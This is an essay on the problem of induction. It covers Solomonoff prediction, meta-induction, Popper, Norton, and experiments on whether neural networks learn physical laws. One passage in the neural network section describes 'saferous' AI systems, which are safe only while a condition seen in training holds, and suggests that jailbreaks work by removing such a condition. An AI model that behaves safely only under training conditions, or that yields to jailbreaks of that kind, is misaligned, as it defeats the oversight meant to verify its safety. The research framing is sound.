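The reason is that for any computable predictor, we can compute a sequence that defeats it. At each step, we run the predictor and choose a symbol to which it gives a probability of 1/2 or less. The sequence is computable because the predictor is. For example, before any data, the counting rule gives a one a probability of 1/2, so we choose a zero. It then gives a one a probability of 1/3, so we choose a one. After one of each, the probability is 1/2 again, so we choose another zero, and the sequence continues 0, 1, 0, 1 for ever. The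 counting rule loses at least one bit on every symbol, slightly worse than tossing a coin, while a very short program that alternates loses nothing.

The average over all computable predictors can't be computable. If it were, a program could use it to generate a sequence that the average always predicts badly. The average would also include a predictor that gets this sequence exactly right, so it would eventually predict the sequence well, which is a contradiction.

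Solomonoff and Leonid Levin, a student of the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, seemed to have a solution. Part of the problem is that no program can list exactly the programs that always produce a next forecast, because no general method can tell which ones will get stuck. Levin's version includes the programs that get stuck, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols may add up to less than one, since some of the weight belongs to programs that have stopped producing output. But a computer can now approximate the average's probability for any record from below, by running more programs for longer and adding their weights as output appears, and the average belongs to the class of things it averages.

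Sterkenburg argues that this fails at the last step. A forecast is the probability of the record with one more symbol, divided by the probability of the record so far. Approximations to both probabilities can only rise, but their ratio can rise or fall. The estimates of the forecast eventually settle, but there is no way to know how close the latest one is, or even whether it is better than the one before.

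Suppose, though, that a program could approximate the forecasts themselves from below. Then we could build a sequence by writing 1s until the approximation put the probability of another 1 above 1/2, which must happen because an endless run of 1s is a computable pattern. We would then write a 0 and repeat the process. The resulting sequence is computable and contains infinitely many 0s, and the predictor gets every one wrong. Sterkenburg's thesis *Universal Prediction* (2018) extends the argument to every higher level of a standard scale of computability and concludes that "Putnam was right".

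Anyone who makes a forecast has to stop calculating at some point. If they follow a fixed rule for when to stop, they are using a computable predictor, so Putnam's argument applies directly.

The argument is sound, but it gives only limited reason for pessimism. It proves that every usable method fails on some sequences, but gives no evidence that real records are among them. Alternating sequences are common, but a sequence that defeats an average over thousands of varied programs would probably look very odd. Ebtekar and colleagues add that one can always include the program that predicts that sequence. Another sequence will then defeat the enlarged average, and including many such programs makes the calculation much slower.

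### Does shortness do any of the work?

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. In the example of the eight ones, the swapping rule was five bits longer than the counting rule. On a computer designed with a built-in command for the swapping rule, the counting rule could be five bits longer instead. The forecast probability of a ninth one would then be 0.12 instead of 0.88.

The usual reply is a theorem that relies on any universal computer being able to imitate any other if it has a translator. If the translators between two computers each take 1,000 bits, the shortest programs for any record differ in length by at most 1,000 bits. Over a record of millions of symbols, the difference per symbol is negligible. Sterkenburg points out that this holds only if one chooses the two computers before the record. For any finite record, one can find two computers that give it probabilities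 differing by as large a factor as one likes. For any two of Solomonoff's predictors, there are also infinite sequences on which their forecasts never converge.

This objection matters in practice because forecasters have a finite record and no agreed computer for measuring description length. It is a version of Goodman's riddle in which the choice of computer replaces the choice of vocabulary.

Sterkenburg's other main criticism is that the guarantee doesn't come from a preference for simplicity. The proof of the loss bound required only that every predictor have some positive weight. Even if long programs had more weight than some short ones, there would still be a fixed limit on how far each predictor could get ahead of the mixture.

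He sets out the supposed justification of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses, in two steps. Solomonoff's predictors favour simple sequences, and these predictors are reliable, so favouring simplicity is reliable. But a theorem shows that they are exactly the predictors that average over every "effective" process, meaning one whose probabilities a computer can approximate from below. If we substitute that description in both steps, the argument no longer supports simplicity. It shows only that predictors which assume an effective process are reliable if the process is effective.

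That seems right about the long run. Something like simplicity still plays a small role, because however one weights an infinite list of predictors, nearly all of them must get tiny weights. One can always describe the few with larger weights as having short names. But the mathematics doesn't determine which predictors get the short names, and over a record of ordinary length that choice can decide the forecast.

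### The view from what we already know

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that people can call almost any preference a preference for simplicity by choosing a suitable code. They respond by measuring a description's length relative to all the information the forecaster already has, which they call an information vantage point. For example, a message that gets somebody the text of *Hamlet* might be the whole play, a compressed file, a short command that downloads it, or, for somebody who knows the play by heart, just the words "Text of Hamlet".

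Formally, a vantage point is a universal computer that can read from a store of data, such as a snapshot of the web. Each program still has a weight of 2^(−length), but it can use anything in the store by pointing to it. If the store includes other programming languages, the choice of the original computer matters much less.

This helps with their puzzle about the function that sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. After seeing only the first point, someone can easily write a program that guesses f(x) = x. Nobody could single out the rival cubic that early without writing in information equivalent to the other two points. This explains the cubic's rigged appearance better than its degree does.

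Their main theorem limits how far any rival can outperform Solomonoff's predictor on the same record. The limit is the information about the record that is in the rival's program but not in the store, plus a small constant. They measure this information as the number of bits the predictor would save on the record if it had the rival's program in its store. So if a rival beats it by 500 bits on next year's football results, having the rival's program would have saved it at least roughly 500 bits. Random digits can make a program very long, but they don't help predict football results, so they don't raise the limit. This makes the theorem stronger than the bound of −log₂ w.

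The theorem is close to a definition, since a predictor with the rival's program in its store could run it. A second theorem adds that a short program, even one that uses random numbers, can't be expected to create more bits of information about the record than roughly its own length in bits. Someone who starts from the same store and adds 50 bits of new code can therefore expect to get ahead by at most about 50 bits.

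As Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge, these theorems show only that no realistic alternative will be much better than their predictor, not that their predictor will be accurate. If next year's symbols are coin tosses, everyone will do equally badly. But the main theorem assumes nothing about the data, so it holds even if an adversary chooses them. Ebtekar and colleagues prefer this to Solomonoff's result, which assumes that a computable process generates the data, because what a forecaster knows can't limit how complicated the world is.

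The assumptions are about forecasters instead. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that nobody can beat their predictor without extra information. They assume that all physical processes, including people who design forecasting methods, are computable, and that the predictor has unlimited computing time. The theorem doesn't cover real forecasters, who have limited time and can lose to somebody with the same information and a faster method.

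The guarantee also holds only for log loss. If the predictor has to name the next symbol instead of giving probabilities, there is a sequence on which all its guesses are wrong. Either "always one" or "always zero" would be right at least half the time on that sequence, although neither rule contains any information about it.

Another difficulty is that the theorem holds for every store. If a group's books and records all described emeralds as grue, "grue" would be the short word for them, and their forecasts of blue emeralds would have the same guarantee as other people's forecasts of green ones. Whichever group turned out to be right would count as having had information that the other lacked. This is close to Goodman's appeal to entrenchment, but it relies on a library instead of on how people have spoken in the past.

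The theorem does limit the loss from being wrong, which Goodman's account does not. If naming the date takes twenty extra bits, people who expected green would lose about twenty bits more than people who expected blue when the first blue stones appeared, and would soon be forecasting blue. That limit is useful to a forecaster who has thousands more emeralds to predict, but much less useful to someone who makes one large decision before the date.

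### Do neural networks favour short programs?

Nobody can run Solomonoff's predictor, so its practical relevance depends on whether real systems resemble it. Ebtekar and colleagues think modern AI systems roughly approximate it, but they call the evidence preliminary.

Some of that evidence concerns untrained networks. Buzaglo and colleagues proved that if you set a wide network's parameters at random, an unexpectedly large share of the settings compute functions that a much narrower network could compute. A random search for settings that fit the data is therefore likely to find one of these simpler functions. Narrow networks can represent small electronic circuits, which are related to short programs but not the same. Ebtekar and colleagues say it is not yet known whether this bias toward simpler functions extends to all short programs, or what it means for the training methods people use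 in practice.

A separate result by Arthur Jacot links a measure of how large a network's parameters are to the size of the smallest circuit that computes the same function. The link holds only under certain assumptions, and it isn't clear that ordinary training makes that measure small.

Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to teach a network Solomonoff's method of prediction directly, by training it on the output of random programs with a time limit and no real data. Networks trained this way do well on new inputs. Ebtekar and colleagues note that the no-free-lunch theorems imply the training data can't fully explain this success, so the network must have had some helpful bias before training.

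In the 2025 study that described neural networks as having an inbuilt Occam's razor, researchers set the parameters of small networks at random and found that functions with short descriptions came up far more often than others. As a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, they measured description length with a Lempel–Ziv compressor, which belongs to the same family as gzip. Sterkenburg finds the result interesting and possibly significant, but sees little meaning in calling the bias an approximation of a universal preference for simplicity, because any computable predictor counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's predictor if one chooses the right universal computer. It remains to be explained which kinds of data suit the networks' particular bias.

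That caution seems justified. There is decent evidence that some networks tend to learn functions that are simple in some sense, but much less evidence that they tend toward short programs in general. The difference matters in practice. Adapting Goodman's riddle, Ebtekar and colleagues invented the word "saferous" for an AI system that is safe while some condition holds and dangerous otherwise. If the condition held throughout training, the training examples fit both "safe" and "saferous". The researchers suggest that most jailbreaks, the prompts that get language models to break their own rules, work by removing such a condition.

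### Is intelligence a kind of compression?

Some supporters go beyond forecasting and identify compression with intelligence. The philosopher Reza Negarestani attacks this view in an essay in the journal Glass Bead, naming Marcus Hutter among those who hold it. He repeats Sterkenburg's point that the argument from simplicity to reliability is circular, and adds that in some contexts a false theory can be simpler than its true rival. He considers simplicity a useful tool, but thinks using it well requires understanding the subject. He would define intelligence by the selective use of compression, and thinks that someone who equates intelligence with compression gives up the concepts needed to make that selection.

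A supporter can fairly answer that a program can contain concepts. Burfoot expected the best compressor of roadside video to contain something like the concept of a car. But Negarestani has a good point that the choice of what to compress matters. Most of a compressed record can be useless for forecasting, as it was with the machine that usually repeats its last symbol, so someone who rewards only the shortest complete file may mostly be rewarding work on bits that don't help prediction.

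His argument from Gödel's incompleteness theorems is less convincing. He reasons that a purely inductive machine could never establish which model of the world it occupies, because it could not prove certain statements about its own system. But a forecaster can predict well without such a proof, and people seem to manage without one.

Negarestani also extends Hume's doubt from the future to the record of the past. He cites Bertrand Russell's suggestion that the world might have begun five minutes ago, complete with people who remember a past that never happened. A more practical worry is that the record may contain errors that compression doesn't reveal. If a thermometer reads three degrees too high every day, its readings will compress to as small a file as the correct temperatures would.

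## What can be promised about a forecast if nothing is assumed about the future?

In 1938 Hans Reichenbach accepted Hume's conclusion that nobody can show that inductive forecasts will come true, or even that they probably will. He thought we could still have a good reason to make them. Suppose a doctor knows that only an operation could save a patient, but doesn't know whether it will. The patient then has a reason to have the operation. Reichenbach defended induction in the same way, and philosophers call his argument a vindication, to distinguish it from the justification Hume asked for.

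His rule was to estimate the long-run frequency as the frequency observed so far. If 70 of the first 100 emails are junk, the estimate is 70 per cent. If the proportion of junk eventually gets as close as you like to some limit and stays there, so do the rule's estimates, because they are those same proportions. If the proportion never settles, no method can find its limit, because there isn't one. So the rule finds the limit if any method does.

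Infinitely many other rules share this property, as Reichenbach knew. One can add any correction to the observed frequency, as long as it eventually shrinks to zero. The counting rule for ones and zeros does this, and so does a rule that estimates 5 per cent for the first million emails and copies the observed frequency afterwards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Reichenbach preferred his own rule because it was easier to handle and, he claimed, carried the smallest risk. His argument still excludes some rules, such as one that always answers "half", because any rule that finds every limit must eventually agree with the observed frequency wherever a limit exists. But the remaining rules can disagree for as long as you like, so the argument doesn't constrain the forecast for any particular date.

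A worse problem is that a sequence can be predictable without having a long-run frequency. In the sequence of one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on, the proportion of 1s swings between about a third and two thirds for ever, yet a very short program predicts every symbol correctly. Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, considers this kind of case the most destructive objection. Reichenbach replied that a method that succeeded on such a sequence would have a high frequency of correct forecasts, which induction would detect. He didn't work out how one forecaster could apply induction both to events and to other forecasters' results, but computer scientists developed a way in the 1990s.

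### A weight for every forecaster

The procedure is called prediction with expert advice. The "experts" can be people, programs or fixed rules, and they needn't be accurate. In each round, every forecaster names a number between 0 and 1. The outcome, also between 0 and 1, is then revealed, and each forecaster is given a loss between 0 and 1, such as the distance between forecast and outcome.

1. Give every forecaster a weight of 1.
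2. Forecast the weighted average of all the forecasts.
3. When the outcome arrives, multiply each forecaster's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a small positive number that sets how fast weights shrink.
4. Go back to step 2.

Copying whichever forecaster has done best so far is simpler, but it can fail badly. Suppose the forecasters are "always one" and "always zero", and ties go to "always one". If the outcomes run 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, the copier is wrong every time, while each forecaster is wrong only half the time. The weighted average gives a forecast that stays near a half and does about as well as either forecaster.

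The guarantee requires the loss to be convex, meaning that the loss of an average forecast is never more than the average of the separate losses. Distance and squared distance both qualify. With N forecasters, a number of rounds n that we know in advance, and η = √(8 ln N / n),

total loss of the combination − total loss of the best forecaster ≤ √[(n/2) ln N]

The left side is the combination's regret. The proof follows the sum of all the weights, W:

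1. A forecaster whose total loss is L ends with a weight of e^(−ηL). W is at least as large as the best forecaster's weight, so ln W ends no lower than −ηL, where L is now the best forecaster's loss.
2. W starts at N. A lemma of Hoeffding's, together with convexity, implies that each round lowers ln W by at least η times the combination's loss in that round, minus η²/8.
3. Putting these together, the regret is at most (ln N)/η + nη/8. The chosen η makes this as small as possible, which gives the square root above.

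The combination can lose heavily only if the total weight falls sharply, which can't happen while one forecaster is doing well. The proof requires no assumption about where the outcomes come from, so the limit holds on every sequence, even if an adversary who knows the procedure picks each outcome to increase its loss.

With 10 forecasters and 10,000 rounds, the limit is about 107, or 0.011 a round. A million forecasters would raise it only to 263, because the limit depends on the logarithm of the number of forecasters. Having few rounds raises the limit per round more. With 10 forecasters and 100 rounds, it is 0.107.

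No procedure could guarantee much less regret. Imagine ten forecasters who guess 10,000 coin tosses at random. Each expects to get 5,000 wrong, but the luckiest of the ten will typically get only about 4,923 wrong. Anyone else also expects 5,000 errors, whatever they forecast, so they should expect to finish about 77 behind the luckiest. Much of the permitted regret therefore comes from not knowing in advance who will be lucky.

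Solomonoff's mixture is a version of this procedure that uses Bayes's rule as step 3 and puts every program on the list. The limit on extra log loss also holds for short lists. With ten equally weighted forecasters, the mixture's total log loss exceeds the best forecaster's by at most about 3.3 bits, however many rounds there are.

### From the theorem to Hume's problem

Gerhard Schurz, a philosopher in Düsseldorf, uses these results to repair Reichenbach's argument. He calls induction about events object-induction, and induction about the success of forecasting methods meta-induction. In *In Search for Optimal Methods* (Schurz, 2023) he sets out two steps:

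1. Meta-induction is optimal among accessible methods, meaning those whose forecasts and track records the forecaster can see. This is a theorem, so it needs no evidence about the world.
2. Up to now, object-induction has forecast better than its accessible rivals, such as astrology and soothsaying. This is an observation about the past. Meta-induction therefore tells us to favour object-induction.

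Schurz holds that this isn't circular, because the rule of trusting methods according to their past success has its own mathematical defence. His version of the procedure can be run without knowing the number of rounds in advance. Its regret per round is at most 1.77 × √(ln N / n), or 0.027 in the example with 10 forecasters. If one of the methods were a real clairvoyant, the combination would soon follow it, which deals with the case that Reichenbach couldn't answer. Ebtekar and colleagues took from Schurz the idea of competing only with accessible methods.

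### Does a small regret give a reason to follow the combination?

Wolpert accepts the mathematics but denies that it solves Hume's problem. His no-free-lunch theorems apply to the combination as they do to any other method. If the loss is the distance between the forecast and the outcome, the combination of "always one" and "always zero" has an average loss of 5,000 over all possible sequences of 10,000 ones and zeros, the same as "always one" alone.

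The difference appears only when we compare the two methods on each sequence separately, which Wolpert calls a head-to-head comparison. If every symbol is a zero, "always one" loses 10,000 and the combination loses at most 59. But the combination does slightly worse on a great many other sequences. Wolpert argues that head-to-head differences give no reason to prefer either method under conventional Bayesian decision theory, which compares expected losses.

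Schurz replied in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem* (2023) that such an average amounts to a uniform prior, an objection Sterkenburg and Grünwald also made. He adds that this prior gives probability zero to the uncountably many infinite sequences on which meta-induction beats inferior methods in the long run. These are the only sequences on which an intelligent method could do well. For cases where an opposite method wins, such as when anti-cross-validation beats cross-validation, he proposes adding that method to the list too. The combination will then do nearly as well as the added method.

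Schurz has the stronger argument, though Wolpert is right about forecasters who already trust a particular prior. The limit holds on every sequence, so under any prior the combination's expected loss is at most 107 more than that of any of the ten forecasters. A forecaster who already trusts one prior doesn't need this guarantee and should forecast from it. But someone who can't choose between several priors can combine the forecasts that each one gives and do nearly as well as the best of them.

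Wolpert's practical objection is harder to answer. Scientists usually consider only a few theories at a time and don't revise them after every observation, so theorems about constantly reweighting theories support little of what scientists do.

The list of forecasters may also grow. Sterkenburg (2019), in a companion paper, argued that Schurz needs a form of optimality that allows for this, since people keep inventing new methods. Schurz answers with a theorem that covers growing lists, provided the number of methods grows more slowly than exponentially. Some such condition is needed because the limit on regret per round is √[(ln N)/(2n)]. If N doubles every round, ln N grows in proportion to n, and the limit stays at about 0.59. The condition seems reasonable, since people can keep track of only so many methods, but the promise still never covers methods that nobody has thought of yet.

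### Has ordinary induction earned its weight?

The second step requires comparing how well different methods have predicted, and so deciding what counts as object-induction. Bakshi (2025), in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, objects that Schurz provides no principled way to identify it. Induction predicts sunrises well but gives little useful guidance on share prices. Sterkenburg suggests leaving object-induction undefined and comparing science as a whole with alternatives such as horoscopes. That is enough for a rough comparison, and few people would dispute the result.

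Even then, the argument gives only limited support for following science. The combination averages everyone's forecasts, so it agrees with science only if science has nearly all the weight. With two forecasters and 10,000 rounds, the leader gets nine tenths of the weight when its total loss is about 93 units lower than the other's. If astrology began to do better tomorrow, the combination would start moving towards astrology. Sterkenburg concludes that the argument can justify following science "for now", but not as a permanent policy. He still judged, in *The meta-inductive justification of induction* (2020), that it comes "remarkably close" to an actual justification of induction. In *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations* (2024), Schurz has since tried to extend the argument from single forecasts to general laws.

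According to Bakshi, the argument doesn't justify even the next forecast, because of Goodman's riddle. If the list includes both "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue", the two have identical records, and therefore identical weights, until the date in the definition of "grue". For the first emerald examined after that date, the combination gives green a probability of a half. If the stones stay green, it will take about 93 of them to give "green" nine times the weight of "grue". The regret guarantee holds throughout, but it gives no reason to favour green for that first emerald.

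Schurz replies that his claim about track records concerns methods people have really used, and nobody has used grue-like ones. This excludes "grue" by appealing to past practice, much as Goodman did. Schurz has also suggested preferring methods with shorter programs, but Bakshi objects that this preference is an inductive assumption.

The philosopher Tomoji Shogenji proposed listing every possible switching date instead of one. Only one of those rules would disagree with "green" about the next stone, so green would get almost all the weight. Schurz points out that this works only for rules that switch once. If rules may switch any number of times, as many rules predict that the next stone will be blue as predict that it will be green. The forecast depends on which methods are on the list, just as Solomonoff's forecast depends on which programs have short names.

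Bakshi's objection seems to refute the claim that the theorem selects ordinary induction without further assumptions. The theorem limits total regret over many rounds but allows a complete failure in the next one. It doesn't imply that the forecaster with the best record will keep doing best, so it is consistent with the meta-level no-free-lunch theorem.

### What happens when the world changes?

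Regret measures performance relative to the forecasters on the list, and all of them may be bad. Suppose ten advisers forecast kettle sales of between 95 and 105 a month, and a new shop across the road cuts sales to 40. If none of the advisers adjusts, any weighted average of their forecasts will stay between 95 and 105, so the combination will be badly wrong every month even though it has almost no regret. Schurz acknowledges that meta-induction can't succeed without competent methods to draw on, and recommends always looking for better ones.

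The guarantee can be useless even when a forecaster on the list is right after the change. Suppose "always one" is right for the first 5,000 rounds and "always zero" is right for the next 5,000. By the halfway point, nearly all the weight is on "always one", and "always zero" needs almost all of the second half to catch up. The combination loses about 5,000 in total, as does each forecaster, so the regret is close to zero even though a person who switched forecasters at the halfway point would have lost nothing.

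One remedy is to add that person to the list. A single switch can happen on 9,999 dates and in two directions, so with the original pair the list has 20,000 members. The limit on regret rises from 59 to 223, but one of the new members loses nothing, so the combination now loses at most 223 instead of about 5,000. (Schurz describes methods that get a similar result by tracking only the original forecasters, provided the switches become rarer over time.) This remedy requires someone to think of allowing one switch between those two forecasts. If the symbols after the break followed a pattern that no member of the list predicts, the limit of 223 on regret would still hold but would be useless.

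### Is there nothing to lose by betting on regularity?

Reichenbach also compared induction to fishing in an unexplored part of the sea. Nobody knows whether there are fish, but a man who wants fish should cast his net, because otherwise he is certain to catch nothing. The philosopher Marc Lange pointed out that this assumes the man loses nothing by casting the net.

Someone storing data loses almost nothing by looking for patterns in it, even if there are none. Wolff (2018), in *Mathematics and Logic as Information Compression by Multiple Alignment, Unification and Search*, treats compression as finding patterns that repeat and merging the copies. If the data contain repeats, merging them saves space. If not, the person can keep the record as it is and has used only some computing time and one extra bit to mark the record as uncompressed.

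Acting on a forecast usually risks more than one bit. Suppose the kettle seller makes £5 on each kettle sold and loses £20 on each one left over. Ordering 100 for July earns £500 if sales stay steady and loses £2,000 if nobody comes. Ordering none earns nothing either way. Ordering 100 is worthwhile only if the chance of steady sales is above 80 per cent, and Reichenbach's argument provides no estimate of that chance.

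Expert advice replaces the claim that there is "nothing to lose" with a limit on the loss. Suppose the two forecasters are "order 100" and "order none", and the seller orders their weighted average each month. Monthly results can differ by at most £2,500, so over ten years the theorem limits the regret to about £16,100. If nobody ever buys a kettle, the seller loses at most that much. If 100 people come every month, the seller makes at least £43,900 of the possible £60,000. To use this method, the seller has to find out each month how many people wanted a kettle, including those who left without one. The seller also has to be able to afford early losses. In the first month the weights are equal, so the seller orders 50 kettles and loses £1,000 if nobody comes.

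## Does a reliable forecast need an explanation of what produces the data?

The kettle seller's advisers all worked from past sales, but someone who knows why people buy kettles could forecast without the sales record. Suppose the shop is the only one in a town of 9,600 households, and each household buys a new kettle when the old one breaks, about every eight years. That makes 1,200 kettles a year, or 100 a month. This forecast for July matches the average of the past six months, but the reasoning also covers situations that the sales record doesn't contain. If manufacturers start making kettles that last ten years, sales will eventually fall to 80 a month. If instead a rival shop takes half the customers, sales will fall to 50 a month.

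Karl Popper and the physicist David Deutsch hold that scientific predictions come from explanations, and that nobody arrives at an explanation by extrapolating from data.

### Conjecture and criticism

Popper accepted Hume's argument but preferred to state the problem as a regress. A principle of induction would be a claim about the world, so learning it from experience would require a second, higher principle, which would require a third, and so on. He concluded that science must work differently, with scientists guessing a theory, deducing from it what should happen in particular circumstances, and checking whether it does. In his view, a failed prediction refutes the theory, while a successful one lets it survive as a guess.

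Deutsch illustrates the weakness of extrapolation with calendars. He had seen a year beginning with "19" on the calendar thousands of times in a row, but he was not surprised when the years began with "20". After 10,000 days of "19", the counting rule for ones and zeros would have given "20" a probability of about one in ten thousand. Checking the calendar every second instead of every day would have made that probability even lower.

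The method in the example fails because it uses only the first two digits. With all four, a short rule, "add one each year", compresses the record very well and correctly predicts 2000. But that rule can fail in the same way. Under Japan's official calendar, the year number goes back to 1 when a new emperor takes the throne, so in May 2019 the year changed from 31 to 1. Nobody could have predicted this from the numbers 1 to 31 alone, but people who knew what the numbers counted expected it, because the emperor's abdication had been public knowledge for more than a year.

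Deutsch makes a similar point about Russell's chicken. A chicken that thinks the farmer is kind will expect more food tomorrow, while one that thinks he is fattening it for slaughter will expect to be killed eventually. Both have the same record of meals, so the difference between their forecasts comes entirely from their explanations.

### Why rely on a theory tomorrow?

The American philosopher Wesley Salmon, a student of Reichenbach's, raised the main objection to Popper in the 1960s and again in a 1981 paper. A theory's test record covers only the past. Someone deciding how many kettles to order for July can deduce 100 from the theory about 9,600 households. But they can deduce a different number from the theory that households replace their kettles every eight years until the end of June and never afterwards, which the sales figures up to June don't refute either. If surviving past tests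 is a reason to expect a theory to succeed in July, Popper's method relies on induction after all. If it isn't, Popper has given no reason to use a well-tested theory instead of a wild guess that nobody has refuted.

Popper argued in *Objective Knowledge* (1972) that it is rational to act on the best-tested theory because it has stood up best to criticism. He added that nobody can have good reasons for expecting the choice to succeed. Alan Musgrave, a follower of Popper's, distinguished a reason for believing a theory from a reason for thinking it true, and argued that surviving severe criticism provides only the first.

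This may be how a sensible person chooses, but accepting it means conceding Salmon's point about forecasts. A seller who asks whether 100 kettles will sell wants to know how likely the theory is to hold in July, and on Popper's account that question has no answer.

Deutsch also replies to the theory that ends in June. He argues that it adds an unexplained exception to a good explanation, which makes it a worse explanation, so we can reject it by argument without waiting for July. This matches how people treat such theories and is more specific than Goodman's appeal to familiar words. But it still leaves a gap, because we have to assume that better explanations are more likely than worse ones to hold tomorrow. That assumption plays the same role as the preference for short programs in Solomonoff's theory.

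### A model of the whole universe

Some admirers of Deutsch think that he has removed the problem of induction. They describe science as reverse engineering, a search for the most compact model of the universe that fits all observations. Such a model relates different places, materials and forces as well as different times. The theory of gravity covers both a bullet that falls and a satellite that stays up, and the "similarity" between them exists only in the theory. On this view, the future is one more region that the model covers, so applying the model there needs no special justification. Only Occam's razor still has to be justified, which they consider a smaller and more manageable problem.

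The objectors answer that compressing known data and applying the result to unseen data are separate steps. One of them imagines walking along a fence. "A post every two metres" describes all the posts so far, but the fence may stop or turn a corner, and the posts already passed don't prove that there is another. A defender of the reverse-engineering view replies that a builder's plan would show how many posts there are. That is true, but the walker would need a reason to think that the plan belongs to this fence and that the builder followed it.

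The objectors seem right about the main point. As with green and grue, a model that covers all of time and one that stops tonight fit the record equally well, so the razor is the only reason to use the first one tomorrow. The defenders are correct that the future isn't special, since a model also goes beyond the data when someone applies it to a distant galaxy or the inside of an unopened box, but this means the same problem arises in those cases too. Another objection is practical, since people had to avoid berries that made them ill long before anyone had a theory of poisons, and doctors in an epidemic need a forecast before they understand the disease.

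### Local facts instead of general rules

John Norton, a philosopher of science in Pittsburgh, tries to dissolve the problem in another way. In a draft chapter called *The Problem of Induction*, Norton (2021) argues that it arises only if inductive inference follows universal rules, because only a universal rule would have to justify itself. He thinks there are no such rules, and that each inference is justified by a fact about its own subject.

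A chemist who has melted one pure sample of bismuth at 271°C can expect other pure samples to melt at the same temperature, because samples of a pure element generally share a melting point. Melting one candle doesn't justify the same conclusion about wax, because waxes are mixtures that differ from one another. Both inferences have the form "this one did, so they all will", and only the chemistry makes the first good and the second bad. This explains why a single case is sometimes enough for a general conclusion when thousands of cases sometimes are not, a question that the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill thought the wisest of the ancients could not have answered.

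The licensing fact needs support as well. As far as anyone knows, all samples of an element share a melting point, but people learned that by induction. John Worrall objects that the chain of support must begin somewhere, with a first generalisation that nothing earlier licenses. Thomas Kelly imagines someone just before they gained their first piece of inductive knowledge. They knew only what they had observed, so they had no general fact to license the first step. Schurz and Paul Thorn add that the licensing facts must become more general the further back the chain goes.

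Norton replies that support in a mature science is more like a web than the ladder his critics picture, in which more general facts are always higher up. For example, the law of conservation of energy supports the claim that nobody will ever build a perpetual motion machine, and results from many parts of physics support that law and one another. Tracing the support back just leads to other parts of physics. To get started, scientists can adopt the general fact they need as a hypothesis, provided they later find independent evidence for it. If they don't find any, they have to withdraw the inference. Some of the support will be circular, and Norton puts the burden on critics to show that a given circle does harm.

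This is a convincing account of how people argue for particular forecasts and why knowing about kettles helps more than knowing about induction, but it is less convincing as an answer to Hume. All the evidence in the web was gathered up to now, and a physics in which the same laws hold only until midnight would be just as coherent. Norton uses conservation of energy as a local fact that rules out perpetual motion machines tomorrow. But the mathematician Emmy Noether proved in 1918 that, in the kind of theory physicists use, conservation of energy follows from the laws being the same at every date. Norton's local fact therefore comes very close to Hume's missing premise, that nature is uniform over time.

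### Forecasting from the closest match

A forecaster with a long record but no theory can search the record for the moment most like the present and predict that what happened next will happen again. Meteorologists call this the method of analogues. It assumes only that similar situations develop in similar ways, and it needs no equations.

The difficulty is how long the record has to be. Suppose D numbers describe the situation, and a good match must agree with the present on each of them to within a fraction ε of its range. Dividing each range into 1/ε steps divides the possible situations into

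(1/ε)^D

boxes. If the system visits all of them about equally often, the record needs roughly that many cases before it is likely to contain one from the same box as the present. With two numbers and a precision of 1 per cent, this is 100², or 10,000 cases, which a daily record reaches in 27 years. With ten numbers it is 10²⁰ cases. A daily record would take about 20 million times the present age of the universe. Accepting a precision of 10 per cent brings that down to 27 million years.

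In the 1960s the meteorologist Edward Lorenz searched five years of weather maps of the northern hemisphere for pairs that closely resembled each other. He found many mediocre matches but no really good ones.

The amount of past data needed to find a close match depends on how many numbers determine the system's behaviour, not on how many are measured. A planet that keeps repeating the same ellipse passes through a single loop of situations, so a hundred well-spaced sightings are enough for a match within 1 per cent. Babylonian astronomers forecast planets from such repetitions without any theory of forces. But covering planets in general takes two numbers for position, two for velocity and one for the mass of the star, and matching all five that closely requires 100⁵, or ten billion, cases. Newton's law of gravitation replaces them all with one short formula, which also works for combinations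 that nobody has seen.

### A model that predicts orbits

A neural network lies somewhere between these two. It has to condense the huge record it learns from, and might find the law in the process. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network does find the law. They simulated ten million solar systems with up to ten planets each. They then trained a 109-million-parameter network, of the same type as a language model, to predict the next position of each body from the earlier ones.

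The model predicted positions extremely well in systems it had not seen, accounting for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation. Its average squared error a hundred steps ahead was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet stays where it is.

Vafa and colleagues then trained the network a little further on a new task, predicting the gravitational force on a planet. In Newton's theory this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², the two masses multiplied together and divided by the square of the distance. If the network had been using something like that law to predict orbits, a few examples should have been enough. They gave it the correct force at 1 per cent of the points along the orbits of our own solar system, and its predictions for the remaining points were poor. They also trained it on forces from thousands of simulated systems and had a program search for the formula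 that best fitted its answers. They did this for five samples of systems and got five different formulas, among them

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. The program always returns some formula, so formulas like these suggest that the answers followed no simple law.

For comparison, Vafa and colleagues gave the same task to a method that looked up the two closest training examples, using the true masses, positions and velocities. The formula search recovered Newton's law from this method's answers every time. So matching past cases can be enough once somebody has worked out which quantities to match, and in this problem working that out was most of what Newton contributed.

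The same researchers found something similar in the board game Othello. Networks trained on records of games nearly always produced legal moves. When the researchers had one of these networks reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one, so the network had learned as much about the board as it needed to produce legal moves.

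### Was the law there after all?

Two groups have since repeated or modified the orbit experiment. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that the extra training damaged what it was supposed to measure. They left the network unchanged and estimated the force from a weighted sum of its internal activity, a method too simple to work out gravity by itself. On 50 sets of systems outside the range of the training data, this estimate had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 for the retrained network. The same method applied directly to the positions reached only 0.45, so some of the accuracy must come from the network's own computation. Internò and colleagues also found that the extra training weakened the network's internal record of speed and distance. The examples used in that training all had a star of the same mass,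 which may have encouraged shortcuts.

This is decent evidence that the first test underestimated what the network contained, but it doesn't show that the network used the force to make its forecasts. The readings were off by about 25 per cent on average, and the formula fitted to them had a 1/r² term plus a remainder, not Newton's product of masses. Vafa and colleagues had also anticipated this kind of test and pointed out that one can often read several descriptions of a situation from the same network without learning which one it uses.

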